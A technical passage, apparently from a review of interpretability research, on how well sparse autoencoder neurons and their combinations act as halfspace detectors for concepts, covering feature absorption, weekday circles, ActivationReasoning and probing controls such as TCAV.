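descriptions, where C(d, j) is the number of ways to choose j neurons out of d. To give a million concepts a description each, an SAE would need a million neurons used singly, 1,414 neurons used singly or in pairs, or 182 if triples are also allowed.

This is only an upper limit, because two neurons may never be active together, and two different pairs may have the same region. In a Top-K SAE, at most k neurons can be active at once, so any larger combination has an empty region, no matter how wide the SAE is.

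### What training finds on artificial data

These theorems concern what some choice of weights could represent. SAE training rewards accurate reconstruction and sparsity, but not placing a boundary between a concept and its neighbours, so researchers have to measure how well trained SAE neurons match concepts.

They use the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

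The F1 score is 1 only if precision and recall are both 1, and a low value of either lowers it. In the first example above, a neuron whose halfspace contains the origin and two other points has a precision of one third and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.5.

Hindupur and colleagues trained SAEs on six clusters in a plane, spaced evenly by angle around the centre and alternating between distances of 1 and 3 from it. One halfspace can separate any outer cluster from the rest. The inner clusters lie inside the triangle formed by the outer ones, so any halfspace that contains an inner cluster also contains at least part of an outer cluster. The ReLU neurons reached an F1 of 1 for an outer cluster but at most 0.5 for an inner one. A freely placed halfspace could reach about 0.67 by containing one inner and one outer cluster, so the trained neurons scored below what a single halfspace can achieve.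 The researchers also designed an SAE whose neurons respond to how close an input is to a prototype, and its best neurons reached an F1 of 1 for both the inner and the outer cluster.

The hull of each inner cluster contains no other cluster, so by the theorem several ReLU neurons together could separate it from the others. Zhang and colleagues tested combinations of neurons on a similar set of eight clusters. They ranked the neurons of each SAE by individual F1 and intersected the regions of the top one, two, three and so on. The SAEs in these examples have 16 neurons, eight times the input dimension.

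| Concept | SAE | F1, one neuron | F1, best combination | Neurons in it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrounded cluster | ReLU | 0.405 | 0.887 | 7 |
| Surrounded cluster | Top-K | 0.441 | 0.958 | 3 |
| Outer cluster | ReLU | 0.475 | 0.996 | 3 |

Detection of the surrounded cluster improved greatly, as the theorem allows. But the outer cluster also needed three neurons in this SAE, even though one halfspace can separate it and one neuron did so in other SAEs. The number of neurons a concept needs may therefore reflect which halfspaces the SAE happened to learn rather than the concept's shape.

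The scores are the best of ten training runs, which is appropriate for testing what is possible but overstates what one run would produce. The ranking method also tends to use more neurons than necessary. When Zhang and colleagues searched all combinations in the smaller SAEs, they got only slightly better F1 scores but used fewer neurons.

### Why adding neurons eventually hurts

In the proof for several neurons, every halfspace contains the whole concept, so adding another costs no recall. Trained neurons usually miss part of the concept, and each one may miss a different part. Since an input must activate every neuron in the combination, recall can only stay the same or fall as neurons are added. (Joining rules with OR, as in Formica and colleagues' ensembles, has the opposite effect.)

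Suppose a concept makes up 10% of the data, and each neuron is active on 90% of the concept and 30% of everything else, independently of the other neurons.

| Neurons | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 90% | 0.39 |
| 2 | 50% | 81% | 0.62 |
| 3 | 75% | 73% | 0.74 |
| 4 | 90% | 66% | 0.76 |
| 5 | 96% | 59% | 0.73 |
| 10 | 99.98% | 35% | 0.52 |

The first few neurons remove many false alarms. After the fourth, few false alarms remain, and the loss of recall outweighs the gain in precision.

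The best number of neurons to intersect depends on how sparse the SAE is. In a very sparse one, each neuron may cover only a small part of the concept, so intersecting even two loses too much of it. In a dense one, the neurons cover most of the concept and much else, so F1 rises slowly over many neurons. Zhang and colleagues found in real data that as neurons were added, F1 fell in sparse SAEs, rose and then fell at intermediate sparsity, as in the table, and rose slowly in dense ones. Across SAEs of the same width, the best number of neurons had a rank correlation of 0.76 to 0.82 with the average number of active neurons per input.

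### Photographs and restaurant reviews

The real data were photographs from *Imagenette*, which covers ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes such as "chain saw" and "tench" (a fish), and sentences from Yelp reviews. The image model DINOv3 turned each photograph into a vector of 768 numbers, and an OpenAI embedding model turned each sentence into a vector of 1,536 numbers. The concepts were the ten image classes and the five possible star ratings.

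In one ReLU SAE, the best single neuron for "tench" had an F1 of 0.446, and a combination of five neurons reached 0.768. For one-star sentences, the best neuron had an F1 of 0.541, and a combination of three reached only 0.590. The labels limit the second result because each sentence has the rating of the review it came from, so a neutral sentence about parking counts as one-star if it appears in a one-star review.

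Over all the SAEs that Zhang and colleagues trained, several neurons together gave the best ReLU score for 13 of the 15 concepts. But with Top-K SAEs included, a single Top-K neuron gave the best score overall for 12 of the 15. One Top-K neuron detected "tench" with an F1 of 0.98, while the best ReLU result was 0.87.

A single Top-K neuron is easy to name, but the region where it is active can be complicated. Whether it is active depends on the other neurons' scores, so the region can have many flat boundaries and several separate pieces, and describing it exactly requires the weights of the whole SAE. A combination of five ReLU neurons takes longer to name, but its region can be described with only five linear inequalities.

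A single halfspace is almost enough to capture each Imagenette class, since a linear SVM trained with the labels separated each class from the other nine with an F1 of about 0.998. The need for several ReLU neurons therefore does not show that the classes have complicated shapes. The best combinations of SAE neurons had an average F1 of 0.752 for ReLU and 0.897 for Top-K. The comparison is not quite fair, because Zhang and colleagues scored the SVM on its own training data and the SAEs learned without labels. Still, chance can't explain the SVM's result, because Imagenette has more than 13,000 images, far more than a flat boundary in 768 dimensions could separate under arbitrary labels.

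This result also weakens an inference by Hindupur and colleagues, who ran a similar test on Imagenette with DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3. They interpret differences between classes in the F1 of ReLU neurons as differences in linear separability. In DINOv3, at least, ReLU neurons score poorly on classes that a flat boundary separates almost perfectly, so a low score can mean that the SAE did not learn the right halfspace.

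### A concept missing from the SAE's training

Zhang and colleagues also trained SAEs on nine of the Imagenette classes and tested whether combinations of neurons could detect the tenth, "tench". The best Top-K score fell from 0.98 to 0.80, and the best ReLU score from 0.87 to 0.74. The ReLU combination had 94% precision but only 61% recall, so it missed about two in five tench images. Boundaries learned for other classes therefore picked out most images of a new one. "Tench" is an easy case, though, because it was the most linearly separable of the ten classes, as measured by the SVM.

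A combination may also be active in parts of the latent space that contain no data, like the endless strip in the worked example. To test this, the researchers generated artificial points outside the convex hull of the data and selected neurons that also excluded these points. When the artificial points made up 20% of the test, only 2.2% of them fell inside the selected regions for Imagenette and 0.6% for Yelp. But giving them more weight made the regions worse at classifying real images, raising the error from 4.1% to 6.6% for ReLU and from 1.9% to 4.9% for Top-K. Most of the artificial points lie in random directions, which probably makes them easier to exclude than realistic near misses, such as a photograph of a different fish.

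### Concepts as lists of attributes

The halfspaces can also come from sources other than SAE neurons. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) proposes that language models represent a concept as the intersection of halfspaces for its attributes. For example, "bird" would be the region where the halfspaces for "can fly", "has feathers" and "lays eggs" overlap. "Eagle" adds "can hunt", so its region lies inside the region for "bird".

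Xiong tested the individual halfspaces on words for animals, plants, food, events and mental processes, using three language models. GPT-4o, another language model, supplied the attributes and labelled which words had them. For each attribute, Xiong computed a direction with a version of Fisher's linear discriminant and put the threshold halfway between the average scores of words with and without the attribute. The halfspaces had an average F1 of 70% to 83%, depending on the model and the type of word, compared with 45% to 50% for random directions.

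These scores are for single attributes, and errors add up when halfspaces are intersected. If each of three halfspaces caught 84% of birds and their misses were independent, the intersection would catch only 59%. Xiong's further tests of whether one concept includes another use graded scores instead of sharp regions, which avoids this problem but doesn't measure it. An intersection also requires every attribute to be necessary. If "can fly" were one of the attributes, even a perfect detector for it would exclude penguins from the birds, although they have feathers and lay eggs.

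## Do these regions match human concepts in language models?

Xiong's halfspaces came from labelled attributes, so each had a name from the start. For SAE neurons, researchers have to work out afterwards which concept, if any, a neuron's region matches. To test this in a language model, Zhang and colleagues used the first letters of tokens as concepts, because nobody can dispute how a token is spelled. These concepts are also nested in a known way, since every token that starts with "st" also starts with "s".

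The researchers used 168,964 tokens from the vocabulary of the language model Gemma-2-2B, all strings of English letters with or without a leading space. They placed each token after two example lines from a spelling exercise and recorded its activation vector after layer 12. They then passed the vectors through 36 ReLU and Top-K SAEs with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 neurons, at six levels of sparsity each. A neuron's region is the set of tokens that activate it.

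A linear probe with one direction per letter identified the first letter of 95.8% of the test tokens. The layer therefore contains first-letter information, so any mismatch between the SAE neurons and first letters would come from the SAE neurons.

### The concept lattice

Suppose an SAE has two neurons and the vocabulary has five tokens.

| Token | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| sun | on | off |
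| stop | on | on |
| star | on | on |
| best | off | on |
| bus | off | off |

A *concept lattice* lists the groups of inputs that the neurons can pick out and records which group contains which. Here it has four entries:

- all five tokens (no neuron required)
- sun, stop and star (A on)
- stop, star and best (B on)
- stop and star (A and B on)

The concept "starts with s" matches the second entry and "starts with st" matches the fourth, so the SAE reproduces both concepts and their nesting. "Sun" has no entry because no combination of active neurons separates it from "stop" and "star". The fourth entry lies inside both the second and the third, which is possible in a lattice but not in a tree, where each concept has at most one parent.

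This strict version fails on real activations because hardly any neuron is active on every token with a given letter. Zhang and colleagues say that a neuron *covers* a concept if it is active on at least 70% of the concept's tokens. Intersecting all the neurons that cover a concept would lose too many of its tokens, since each neuron misses different ones. For 84% of the letters in Top-K SAEs and 99% in ReLU SAEs, the intersection contained less than 70% of the letter's tokens. So they assign each concept the region of the smallest neuron that covers it, or no region if that neuron is active on more than half of all tokens.

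### Regions that are too large

A region counts as a match for a letter if it contains at least 70% of the tokens that start with that letter and at least 70% of the tokens in the region start with it. Only 5% of the 936 SAE-letter pairs met both thresholds (9% for Top-K SAEs and 2% for ReLU SAEs). Choosing the neuron with the highest F1 for each letter also gave 5%, so the preference for small neurons does not explain the low match rate.

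The most common outcome, at 55%, was a region that contained almost all the tokens starting with a given letter but was 2.7 times as large as that set of tokens. With a median recall of 97%, this implies a precision of about 36%. Many of the extra tokens have the letter in second place, and Zhang and colleagues describe the typical region as "the letter near the start". This description is loose, because the region for "b" also contains "getBean" and "listBox", where the "b" is the fourth or fifth letter but begins a new word inside the token. The tokens that the regions miss are mostly not English, such as Indonesian verbs starting with "ber".

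In 61% of the combinations, the assigned region contained no other whole letter, so a weaker test that checked only for confusions between letters would have passed these regions. But only 50 of the 570 had a precision of 70% or more.

### How one rule scores both 0.93 and 0.55

Zhang and colleagues also tried to describe the regions in words. They gave the language model Claude Haiku 5.5 30 tokens from inside a region and 30 from outside, and asked for a rule of at most 20 words. In a separate query, they gave the model only the rule and new tokens, and asked it to select the tokens that satisfied the rule. For the region assigned to "b", the rule had an F1 of 0.93 on held-out tokens but 0.55 on the whole vocabulary.

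This gap arose because the sample contained fixed numbers of tokens from each group, whereas most of the vocabulary lies outside any one region. It differs from the overfitting of the CLIP rules because the held-out tokens were new. Suppose a rule accepts 94% of a region's tokens and 8% of all others. On a sample of 100 tokens from the region and 100 from outside it, the rule accepts 94 correctly and 8 wrongly, for an F1 of 0.93. On a full vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, 5% of them in the region, it accepts 470 correctly and 760 wrongly, for an F1 of 0.54.

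The balanced samples also changed which description looked best. On these samples, across the oversized regions, "contains the letter" scored 0.78 and "starts with the letter" scored 0.56. On the whole vocabulary, every description the researchers tried scored between 0.55 and 0.65. A balanced sample favors broad rules because it includes few of the tokens they wrongly accept. A held-out test of a region therefore needs new inputs in realistic proportions.

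### Does "st" stay inside "s"?

For the nesting test, Zhang and colleagues used 1,614 pairs of concepts in which one contains the other, such as the prefixes "st" and "s", the prefixes "str" and "st", or weekdays and words about time. Testing these pairs on 36 SAEs gave 58,104 comparisons. As a control, they replaced the tokens for each two-letter prefix with a random subset, of the same size, of the tokens for its first letter.

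| Assigned regions | All pairs | Two-letter prefix and letter | Random subset and letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller concept's region inside the larger's | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Both concepts have the same region | 39.4% | 38.2% | 64.1% |
| Neither region inside the other | 29.3% | 26.8% | 1.4% |
| Larger concept's region inside the smaller's | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Larger concept has no region | 30.1% | 34.3% | 34.3% |

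The 0.8% figure partly reflects a shortage of specialised neurons. An SAE with no neuron for "wa" has to assign it the region for "w", so the two concepts share a region. Random subsets, which no neuron should represent, mostly share regions in the same way.

The 27% of prefixes whose regions are not nested are harder to dismiss, because this happened to only 1.4% of the random subsets. In one SAE, "tw" was assigned the region for "w" instead of "t", because both regions cover tokens starting with "tw" and the region for "w" happened to be smaller. The larger concept's region, where there was one, still covered the prefix 96% of the time, so a prefix usually lies inside its letter's region even when its assigned region does not. Weekdays and other word lists often had their own neurons, but 60% of their regions were not nested with that of the broader group, compared with 13% for random subsets.

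Starting from the neurons gives better matches, but only for a minority of them. For a given neuron, the researchers considered the others that were active on at least 70% of its tokens and picked the one active on the fewest tokens overall. When this broader neuron was active on less than 1% of all tokens, its description was a more general term for the first neuron's in 70% of the pairs tested. For example, neurons for Reuters and CNN fell under one for news media. But for 87% of the neurons that had a broader one, the broader neuron was active on more than 10% of all tokens, and its description was a more general term in only 3% of the pairs tested.

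Some intersections of two neurons were also readable. Of 120 pairs that were active together much more often than chance, 31% had an intersection that a short rule described with an F1 above 0.7. One neuron for forms of "add" and another for verbs of sorting and arranging were both active on verbs such as "add", "insert" and "delete", and a rule described this intersection with an F1 of 0.94. Like the 0.93 for "b", these scores come from samples with fixed group sizes. When Zhang and colleagues compared the well-described intersections with the tokens that their rules accept, the median F1 was 0.50.

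### Feature absorption

A neuron can also miss clear examples of its concept. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied a neuron in another Gemma-2-2B SAE that seemed to detect "starts with S", with an F1 of 0.81. It was inactive on the token "short", although a linear probe classified that token correctly and the language model could spell it. A neuron specific to the word "short" was active instead.

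The second neuron had replaced the main neuron as the source of the "starts with S" direction, which the researchers call *feature absorption*. Its output vector was only about a fifth as aligned with the probe's "starts with S" direction as the main neuron's, but the second neuron was about five times as active, so it added a similar amount of that direction. Switching it off sharply reduced the language model's preference for the correct letter. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from its output vector, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

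Absorption happens because it lowers the training penalty while keeping reconstruction perfect. Let p be the direction for "starts with S" and q the direction for "short", at right angles and each of length 1. The token "short" produces p + q, while other S tokens produce p alone. With one neuron for each direction, "short" activates both with an output of 1, so the penalty on the summed outputs is 2. If the second neuron's output vector points along p + q instead, that neuron alone can reconstruct the token with an output of √2, which reduces the penalty to about 1.41.

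Both solutions use halfspaces. If x and y are the amounts of p and q, the neuron for "starts with S" could be active when x > 0.5, which includes "short" at (1, 1). Absorption tilts the boundary, changing the condition to x − y > 0.5, which excludes (1, 1) but keeps the other S tokens at (1, 0). In a simulation by Chanin and colleagues, a general feature occurred in 25% of inputs and a specific one in 5%, always together with the general one. The general neuron learned to switch off when the specific feature was present, so it had perfect precision but only 80% recall.

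They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. Researchers usually name a neuron by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly, which makes absorption hard to notice because the missing cases are not among those inputs. An engineer who used a neuron affected by absorption to monitor for deception could miss whole types of it.

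Zhang and colleagues reinterpret absorption as an overlap between two concepts, neither of which contains the other. In one SAE, the main neuron for "s" missed 682 test tokens, and another neuron absorbed 306 of them. That neuron responds to "st" anywhere in a token, including "estanding" and "RestController", and only 56% of the tokens it responds to start with "s". In the five-token example, A would switch off on "stop" and "star" while B stays on.

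They report that 99.99% of the absorbing neurons' regions neither contain the main neuron's region nor lie inside it. This figure is consistent with both accounts, because absorption means that the main neuron is off where the other is on, and Chanin and colleagues' simulation also produces two regions that don't overlap. The better evidence is that about half of the tokens that activate the absorbing neurons don't start with the letter in question. Many of these neurons respond to a word and its translations, such as "home", "hogar" and "zuhause", and that concept is not a special case of "starts with h". Sparsity can still be the cause, since activating one neuron incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than activating two, whether the concepts are nested or merely overlap.

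Changing the sparsity replaces one fault with another. These are averages over the letters for Top-K SAEs with about 65,000 neurons, where a "specific neuron" is one with at least half of its tokens in the letter:

| Active neurons per token | Main neuron active when a specific one is | Main neuron's precision | Main neuron's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 41% | 80% | 0.39 |
| 160 | 91% | 42% | 0.55 |
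| 640 | 99% | 16% | 0.19 |

When 40 neurons are active, the main neuron does not activate on many tokens that specific neurons activate on. When 640 are active, it activates on at least half the tokens for each of about nine different letters.

In Top-K SAEs, most of the tokens that the main neuron misses are still in its halfspace. In SAEs with 20 active neurons per token, the main neuron's score was positive on 85% to 96% of the tokens where a specific neuron was active and the main one was not. The main neuron was inactive on these tokens because other neurons had higher scores. Counting every token with a positive score as a detection would recover them, but would probably also cause more false alarms.

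### Weekdays on a circle

Starting with a given letter is a yes/no property, so a region could in principle represent it. Other concepts have several ordered values. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) grouped SAE neurons with similar output vectors and examined the part of the activation vectors that each group reconstructed. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week and the months of the year each formed a circle in calendar order.

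The researchers then tested whether language models use the circle. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 questions such as "Two days from Monday is" correctly. They moved the representation of the starting day to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation vector with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as strongly as replacing the entire vector.

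A halfspace can detect an arc of such a circle. If the seven days are equally spaced around a circle of radius 1, about 51.4 degrees apart, then the position along the direction of Wednesday is 1 for Wednesday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Thursday, and negative for the other days. A threshold of 0.8 therefore picks out Wednesday. Other halfspaces can pick out the weekend, or Monday to Friday. A straight line crosses a circle at most twice, so no halfspace in this plane can pick out Monday and Thursday without also including either Tuesday and Wednesday or Friday, Saturday and Sunday.

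Two halfspaces can isolate Monday and Thursday from the other days by forming a narrow strip around the line between them. An intersection of halfspaces can isolate any group of days, because none of the seven points lies in the convex hull of the others. But a convex region that contains all seven days also contains the centre of the circle. If other words lie there, detecting "is a day of the week" requires another dimension. Engels and colleagues found an "intensity" direction that could help, which makes the shape more like a cone.

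Even a perfect set of seven detectors, one for each day of the week, loses the order of the days. The Wednesday detector gives the same "no" for Thursday as for Sunday. On the circle, "two days later" is a rotation of about 103 degrees from any starting day, whereas yes/no detectors need a separate rule for each starting day.

The rules lose more if the points between the days mean anything. Engels and colleagues found almost nothing between neighbouring days in ordinary data, but phrases such as "very late on Monday" moved the representation towards Tuesday. They took this as a sign that the circle represents time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) repeated the test in *Spokes, not a Ring*, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, and reached a different conclusion. Clock times moved a day's position by at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days. Irrelevant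 phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far as the clock times did.

Moving the representation up to halfway towards the next day in sentences like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A push of the same size in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours. When a sentence expressed doubt between two days, the representation moved inwards from one of the days, not along the arc between them.

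Describing the weekdays as separate regions seems to miss little of what lies between them. When Gupta and colleagues moved the representation steadily around the circle in an early layer, the language model's output changed slowly near each day and quickly in between. We would expect this pattern from seven separate regions, though part of it comes from the scores of the weekday tokens themselves.

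Context is a bigger problem for a fixed boundary. In 16-token excerpts from web pages, the typical spread of a single day's positions was 0.65 times the circle's radius, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart. Most of this spread came from the preceding text, which shifted all seven days together. Subtracting each excerpt's shift reduced the spread to 0.23 radii. A halfspace in this plane would therefore confuse neighbouring days in many contexts, unless it also used dimensions that correct for the shift.

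### Curves that many neurons share

Temperatures, ages and colours do have meaningful values in between. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found that such concepts lie along smooth curves and surfaces, or *manifolds*, in a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B. They describe two ways an SAE could represent a manifold. It could *capture* the manifold with a small, fixed group of neurons whose outputs vary together, like coordinates, or *tile* it with different neurons responding to different stretches.

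The five types of SAE they trained did something in between. Most neurons responded to a limited stretch of the manifold, but the stretches overlapped, and a good reconstruction required many more neurons than the manifold has dimensions. Bhalla and colleagues call this *dilution*. A user who inspected one neuron would see a detector for a narrow range of values and might not realise that it belongs to a larger structure.

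The years a neuron responds to need not be consecutive. Some neurons responded to the last digit and were active once every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. A single halfspace can select every tenth year if the curve of years winds like a spring, because a flat boundary can cut the same arc from every turn. The region is then convex in latent space even though the years it selects are scattered.

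The researchers grouped neurons by whether they tend to be active together or to exclude each other. This recovered known groups for temperature and colour, and found a new one for degrees of uncertainty in scientific text. Comparing the neurons' output vectors, as Engels and colleagues had done, did not separate the known groups clearly.

### Logic on SAE activations

The mismatches matter less if someone can combine and adjust the neurons until they work as detectors. *ActivationReasoning* (Helff, Härle and colleagues, 2025) does this in three stages.

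1. *Find the concepts.* From labelled tokens, the method builds a detector for each concept. It can use the single neuron whose average output differs most between tokens with and without the concept, a weighted sum of several such neurons, or a small decision tree on the neurons' outputs. It sets the threshold that gives the highest *balanced accuracy*, the average of the detector's accuracy on positive and on negative examples.
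2. *Turn activations into propositions.* While the language model reads a text, the method compares each concept's score with its threshold, either for every token or for the average over the text. A score above the threshold makes the proposition true.
3. *Apply the rules.* A user supplies rules such as "Bridge and San Francisco and USA implies Golden Gate Bridge". The method applies them repeatedly until no new proposition follows. It can then add the output vectors for a concluded concept to the language model's activations, to steer its answer.

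With a ReLU SAE, even a detector based on a weighted sum of neuron outputs usually picks out a region that isn't convex. Suppose two neurons output ReLU(a1) and ReLU(a2), and the concept is present when the average of these outputs exceeds 1. The average is 1.5 at both (a1, a2) = (3, −5) and (−5, 3), but 0 at their midpoint, (−1, −1).

Helff and colleagues tested the method (AR in the table) on three reasoning tasks. PrOntoQA requires chains of one to five deductions. Rail2Country requires matching the colours of a train's carriages to a country's flag, and a harder version replaces colour words with similes such as "coloured like a tomato". ProverQA has logic problems in more natural language.

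| Task | Llama-3.1-8B | With AR | Gemma-2-9B | With AR | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA, one step | 51.0% | 95.0% | 48.5% | 93.5% | 97.3% |
| PrOntoQA, five steps | 50.3% | 95.3% | 47.9% | 93.5% | 66.4% |
| Rail2Country, colour words | 41.0% | 74.7% | 35.3% | 93.7% | 82.7% |
| Rail2Country, similes | 29.7% | 62.7% | 25.7% | 86.0% | 69.0% |
| ProverQA, easy | 43.6% | 92.8% | 39.4% | 94.0% | 81.0% |
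| ProverQA, hard | 36.8% | 70.8% | 25.8% | 69.6% | 46.4% |

The 95% score on PrOntoQA mainly shows that the detectors recognised each problem's starting facts, which were all the language model's activations had to supply. The researchers entered the rules into the logic engine, which makes five deductions as reliably as one, so the score stayed steady as the number of deductions increased. The models in the comparison had to make the deductions themselves, and they answered without first writing out their reasoning.

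The similes are a better test of the detectors. Helff and colleagues built the detectors from texts with explicit colour words, but with Gemma-2-9B they still gave 86% correct answers on the similes, which had no colour words. The detectors therefore responded to more than the words in their training examples. However, the task has only a few colours, so each detector has few alternatives to beat.

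### Near a concept, or good enough to detect it?

Safety categories such as hate speech and self-harm have vaguer boundaries than colours. On BeaverTails, a dataset with 14 such categories, Helff and colleagues compared their detectors with a baseline that used the most active neuron for each category.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Most active neuron | 57.9% |
| Single neuron, chosen and thresholded with labels | 73.4% |
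| Weighted sum of neurons | 79.2% |
| Decision tree on neurons | 83.0% |

Guessing would score 50%, so the most active neuron is a poor detector. This fits the finding that regions in Gemma-2-2B rarely coincide with letters. The large gains in the other rows are also compatible with that finding, because Zhang and colleagues tested single neurons with their thresholds fixed at zero, whereas ActivationReasoning uses labels to choose neurons, combine them and move the thresholds. A region that roughly matches a concept can be a good starting point for a detector even if it does not detect the concept well by itself.

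Labels can't supply information that the neurons lack, and the decision tree reached only 62% for misinformation about ethics, laws and safety. As with the probe for stripes, most of the texts it flagged would be false alarms if the concept were rare. The detector could still select texts for a person to review, but it would be a bad basis for blocking them automatically.

When a concept has labels, the obvious alternative to an SAE detector is a linear probe trained on the original activation vectors. Chanin and colleagues found that no SAE neuron matched the probe's average F1 at detecting first letters. The case for SAE-based detectors is stronger when a concept has no labels yet, as with the neurons for scientific uncertainty, or when a user wants to see which parts a decision combines. For a concept that someone can already label, the SAE detector should have to outperform the probe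 on the same data.

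## Does the network use the region, or does the region only correlate with the concept?

A detector can make no errors on new data even if it plays no part in how the network computes its output. TaxiNet's "shadow present" rule raised no false alarms on held-out images, but that could happen in two situations where the network doesn't use shadows.

In one case, the layer contains no information about shadows. Suppose the team took every picture on the same morning, so that all the images from left of the centre line show a shadow and none from the right do. A rule that picks out planes on the left then has perfect precision and recall for "shadow present". Testing the rule on held-out images from the same morning can't reveal the mistake.

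In the other, the layer does contain the information, but later layers ignore it. Take a made-up network that estimates the plane's distance p from the right edge of the runway. One of its layers has two neurons,

a1 = p + s and a2 = p,

where s is 1 if there is a shadow and 0 if not, and the network's output is simply a2. The halfspace a1 − a2 > 0.5 detects every shadow without error, yet the output is the same with or without one.

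### Random labels and random networks

The weakest tests only check whether a detector's success depends at all on the trained network. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to read a word's part of speech from the activation vectors of ELMo, an early language model. They also trained probes on a *control task*, for which they assigned each distinct word one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn the control task only by recognising individual words and memorising their tags. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

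| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The hidden layer added 0.1 points on the real task and more than 21 points on the meaningless one, so the flexible probe's accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Measuring selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer gave higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because the first layer makes individual words easier to recognise.

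Each word must keep the same random tag every time it occurs, because no probe could beat chance on new text if the tag changed randomly at each occurrence. For images, the tags can be assigned to classes instead of words. The rule for "line" has a selectivity near zero when the control is Formica and colleagues' arbitrary union "1 or 6", although that union was one of the easiest to capture.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that such control tasks are too unlike real language, since a lookup table with no learned parameters solves them as well as possible. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random tags dropped substantially when the probed network had random weights. The control score therefore depends on the layer as well as the probe. Researchers still use the method, for example in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African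 Languages* (2025), and Barez and colleagues include it in their 2026 survey.

Another control trains the same kind of detector on a network with random weights. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model described each SAE neuron from examples and used the description to judge which highlighted words had activated it. In the larger models, the scores for trained and random networks were similar. When the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, the scores fell to near chance.

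The likely reason is that random layers still preserve which token they received. An SAE neuron that responds to one word is easy to describe, and it can be found even in an untrained network. But in the trained networks, SAE neurons responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, while those in the random networks stayed tied to one or a few. A readable SAE neuron is therefore weak evidence that the network learned something, unless the neuron responds to different words with related meanings.

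*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) randomised parts of the SAE instead. The partly random SAEs scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.69 against 0.72 on detecting concepts with a few SAE neurons. This doesn't show that random halfspaces are good detectors, because two of the three designs restricted only the output vectors, and the SAE could still learn which inputs activate each neuron. The partly random SAEs also matched the trained ones on a benchmark of targeted edits to the language model (0.73 against 0.72), which is more worrying for the tests below because it means that experiments that intervene on a network need random controls as much as probes do.

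### Tracing a rule back to the image

Heat maps can help identify the first of the two situations, in which a "shadow" rule detects position. The TaxiNet team computed which pixels most affected the neurons in each rule. For "centre line present", the map highlighted the centre line, and for shadows and skid marks it highlighted the shadow of the plane's nose and the skid marks. If a rule had relied on position, its map should have highlighted the line or the runway's edges instead. When the centre line was missing, the maps did not clearly show what the network relied on.

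This is decent evidence that the rules respond to the right part of the image, though a few pictured examples can't establish that they always do. Kim and colleagues also cite work in which heat maps from randomised networks resembled those from trained ones, so a map that outlines the obvious object may depend little on training.

Heat maps cannot detect the second situation. In the made-up network, a map for a1 − a2 would highlight the shadow perfectly, because it traces the neurons back to the image and leaves out everything after them. *Concept Activation Regions* compares the parts of the input that raise the concept density with the parts that affect the prediction. The correlation between the two was below 0.25 in absolute value on all three datasets. The paper counts this as a success, since a map for one concept should differ from a map for the whole prediction, but a network that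 didn't use the concept could give the same result.

### The TCAV score

Testing for use means looking at what happens after the layer. Kim and colleagues do this with the *TCAV score* (for "testing with concept activation vectors"). Let h(a) be the score of some class when the layer's activation vector is a, and let v be a CAV of length 1. The sensitivity of an input is

S = ∇h(a)·v,

where the gradient ∇h(a) lists how fast the class score changes with each neuron. If S is positive, a tiny step along v raises the class score. The TCAV score is the share of the class's inputs for which S > 0. If 45 out of 50 zebra pictures have positive sensitivity to "striped", the score is 0.9.

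Kim and colleagues recomputed the CAV about 500 times and used a two-sided t-test, corrected for multiple tests, to check whether the average score differed from 0.5. In two well-known image classifiers, the results matched common sense, with "red" important for fire engines and "striped" for zebras.

The made-up network shows how the score can mislead. Its output is a2, so the gradient is (0, 1) for every image. If shadows are equally common at every position, the difference of means points along (1, 0) and S = 0, as it should. But an estimated CAV is never exactly (1, 0), and a tiny error can move the score to either extreme. An estimate of (1, 0.001) gives every image positive sensitivity and a score of 1, while (1, −0.001) gives a score of 0.

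Wenkmann and Garreau prove that the CAV becomes more stable as the number of random images grows, but the TCAV score may not, because at inputs with zero sensitivity even a tiny error in the CAV determines the sign of the measured sensitivity. Averaging the scores from s independent runs gives a score whose variance is proportional to 1/s.

Averaging doesn't help if the errors all go the same way. The 500 runs share the same concept images, and if those images happen to show planes slightly further left than average, nearly every run gives a score of 1. The t-test then shows a highly significant effect of shadows on a network that doesn't use them. This may partly explain a result in Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021). *Robust Semantic Interpretability* tested pairs that should be unrelated, such as colour for aprons and texture for great white sharks, and the t-test found a significant effect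 every time.

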